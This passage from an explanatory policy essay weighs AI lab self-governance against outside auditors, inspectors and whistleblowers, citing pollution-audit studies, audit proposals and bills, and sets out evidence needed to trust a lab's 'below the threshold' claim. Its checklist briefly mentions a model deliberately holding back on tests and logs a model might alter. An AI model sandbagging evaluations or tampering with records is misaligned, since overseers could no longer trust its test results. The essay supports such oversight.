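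Members improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the program's good reputation.

Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have truthfully reported progress and credited Responsible Care for it. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the program had probably added little.

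The study covers one program, and its models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved. It applies to AI labs in one important respect, since they also set their own targets and mostly assess their own progress. But the association had about 180 members, so a little-known polluter could hide behind the industry's reputation. That is harder for the leading AI labs, because there are only a few and journalists watch all of them.

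King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where another researcher judged self-regulation highly successful. There were few nuclear operators, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish a plant that the industry's own inspectors had criticized. The inspectors twice passed their assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. AI labs are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable regulator.

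Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when they kept a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat from a regulator. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

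These results give reasons for both confidence and doubt about AI labs. Several labs published safety frameworks before any law required them to, but officials don't yet watch labs as closely as environmental inspectors watch factories. The study doesn't show whether the same relationship holds for AI, though its finding about past behavior gives outsiders a simple check: whether a lab kept its earlier promises when they became expensive.

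### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors are an obvious remedy for weak self-policing, but they can fail for the same reasons. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

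- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors often recorded a figure just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

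The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives mattered as well as their character. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator was willing to punish serious offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the study.

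Gujarat's ordinary audit system had respectable formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than it cost to take and analyze the samples properly, so a very cheap audit is a warning sign by itself.

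The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. The conflict of interest probably does carry over to AI, since an evaluator that depends on a lab for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient.

Re-checking a test of an AI model would be harder in one respect than re-checking a measurement of chimney smoke, because two good teams of testers may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument can expect similar answers. But smoke changes from day to day, so re-checking the AI test would be easier in that a second team can use exactly the same copy of the model.

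### The case for letting labs judge themselves

Defenders of self-governance argue that the people who build a model understand it best. They know what data it was trained on, which tests it has already seen and where earlier versions failed. An inspector with a checklist may spend weeks on a risk the staff settled long ago and miss the one that worries them.

Labs can also act quickly. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, while Congress may take years to write a rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. A law can also set the wrong threshold. If it covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a more efficient model could be just as capable but fall below the threshold.

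Secrecy is another reason to keep the judgment inside the lab. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain dangerous information, and each outsider with access to the weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Defenders of self-policing can also argue that informal pressure works without fines, because staff can refuse work they think is reckless, and labs can share methods and embarrass a rival that falls behind.

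Finally, government inspectors may be weak. An AI inspectorate could suffer from the same staff shortages and alleged political interference as BIS, and have trouble matching the salaries that labs pay.

These are good reasons for labs to do much of the testing and for the law to leave them some freedom over methods, but weaker reasons for a lab to be the only judge of the results. Applied Materials' trade specialists knew their machines better than BIS did, and their expertise helped them argue in detail for the wrong conclusion. Responsible Care had the informal pressure that defenders describe, including thousands of meetings a year where firms could compare their practices, yet its members improved no faster than other firms. The weakness of inspectors is the most serious of the four points, because a poor inspection can give false reassurance. But in nuclear power, industry experts did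 most of the inspecting with the backing of a regulator that had real powers, so labs and governments don't have to choose between industry expertise and outside regulation.

### Proposals for outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing labs. Auditors would verify a lab's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look at the whole organization, including models that only staff use. They could examine training processes, the use of computing power and records of decisions, and interview employees.

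The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next level requires more access to private information, and the plan recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

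The plan's warning that a lab's systems can change within days is especially useful. A finding would include the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. Some contributors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know better than most people what labs currently let testers see.

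The White House has secured a much looser promise. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The underlying accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

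If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will look a lot like the ordinary system in Gujarat. It would be weaker in one way, because Gujarat's plants had to send their audits to a regulator that could punish them.

Two bills in Congress would make audits compulsory. One, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. That support is welcome, but a large lab can afford audits more easily than its smaller rivals.

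The other bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of leading labs twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could give the public auditors but take away state rules such as California's. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours of its release.

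Other proposals concern who would choose and supervise the auditors. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that can fine or expel stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency. The power to penalize members and the government supervision both matter, because Responsible Care had neither.

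The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat experiment because an evaluator's income would no longer depend on pleasing the lab. Adding random assignment and repeat tests would bring it closer.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

An auditor usually examines agreed questions at an agreed time. An inspector with a legal right of access could arrive after an incident, ask for any record and talk to any employee. The EU's AI Office has some of these powers, and Anthropic has begun admitting embedded evaluators voluntarily. A lab can end voluntary access when it becomes uncomfortable, though on a normal day it may look similar to access required by law.

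Employees can reveal things that neither auditors nor inspectors know to ask about, such as a test that someone stopped early. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people than California's law, including contractors, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection.

Labs can reasonably worry that a whistleblower will reveal trade secrets or instructions that help an attacker. A government office with secure systems and technical staff could receive whistleblowers' reports without making them public. Legal protection for whistleblowers still has limits, since one who owns shares in the lab may lose money if the report delays a release.

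### Cost, secrecy and dependence

The fee for an audit is a small problem for a large lab. Suppose an audit takes 20 specialists a year at $500,000 each, or $10 million in total. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Exempting small developers solves most of this problem, as long as officials can still require an audit of a small developer with an unusually dangerous model.

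Delay costs more than the fee. If a new model would earn $3 billion a year, holding it back for a month costs about $250 million in revenue, or 25 times the fee. Auditors can shorten the wait by working alongside the lab during development. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The dispute over when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed shows how hard it is to reconstruct a decision afterward.

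Secrecy is a stronger objection, but companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to security firms they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the lab's premises. The public would then see a summary and have to trust the people who wrote it, so it matters even more who they are and who pays them.

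Paying auditors from a central fund would remove only part of their dependence on labs. AI evaluators also need labs to keep giving them access, a concern that influenced METR's report on OpenAI. A legal right of access would fix that more reliably than central funding. Companies choose and pay their financial accountants too, which makes the comparison between AI auditors and accounting firms in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* less reassuring.

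Auditors may also have too little reliable science to apply. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Judges accepted antiharassment policies without asking whether they worked, and a court or regulator could treat an AI audit the same way.

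Poor tests weaken a lab's own assessment as well as an auditor's, so they are no reason to prefer self-governance. When tests are poor, an auditor should be free to report that nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

### What it takes to believe "below the threshold"

Suppose a lab announces that its new model is below its threshold for cyberattacks because the model can't break into a well-defended network without expert help. Since this announcement allows the lab to release the model with fewer safeguards, it deserves less trust than an announcement that a model has reached a threshold, such as OpenAI's statement that Astra had reached the company's Critical level.

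How much the announcement should reassure an outsider depends on how often the lab's process would miss a dangerous model. Suppose the outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold, and the lab clears 98% of models that are under it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Chance that the process misses a dangerous model | Remaining chance that the cleared model is dangerous |
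|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 19% |

If the process misses nine dangerous models in ten, the announcement is almost worthless, even if everyone at the lab is sincere. The outsider therefore needs evidence about the process as well as its result:

1. The exact wording of the threshold, when the lab wrote it, and any changes since testing began.
2. Proof that the testers examined the model the lab is releasing, both with and without its safeguards, and not an earlier version.
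3. The tools, time and computing power the testers used. A serious attacker may use more of all three.
4. The number of attempts and all the results, including partial successes.
5. Evidence that the tests can detect danger, for example because a model already known to have the ability fails to get through them.
6. Evidence that the model wasn't holding back, such as results after extra training meant to bring out its full ability.
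7. Logs that neither the model nor the team that wants to release it could alter.
8. The names of the outside testers, who chose and paid them, what the lab withheld from them and whether they could publish without its approval.
9. A repeat of some tests, chosen at random, by a team that didn't see the first results.
10. The names of those who made the decision, any written objections and the planned release date when they made it.
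11. The changes that would cancel the finding, such as new tools or further training, and what the lab would do then.

Testers can miss a rare success if they make too few attempts. If a model can break into the test network once in every 200 tries, testers who make 50 attempts have a 78% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once. Fifty failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 6%.

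Labs could publish several of these items now, including the threshold's history, the number of attempts and the terms they gave to outside testers. Others would be unsafe to publish in full because detailed results could help an attacker, but an auditor or government inspector could check them privately. A lab can't run the independent repeat itself, because someone else has to choose the testers and the tests. Until that happens, banks, hospitals and other outsiders who would suffer if the claim were wrong should plan their defenses as if the model might be over the threshold.
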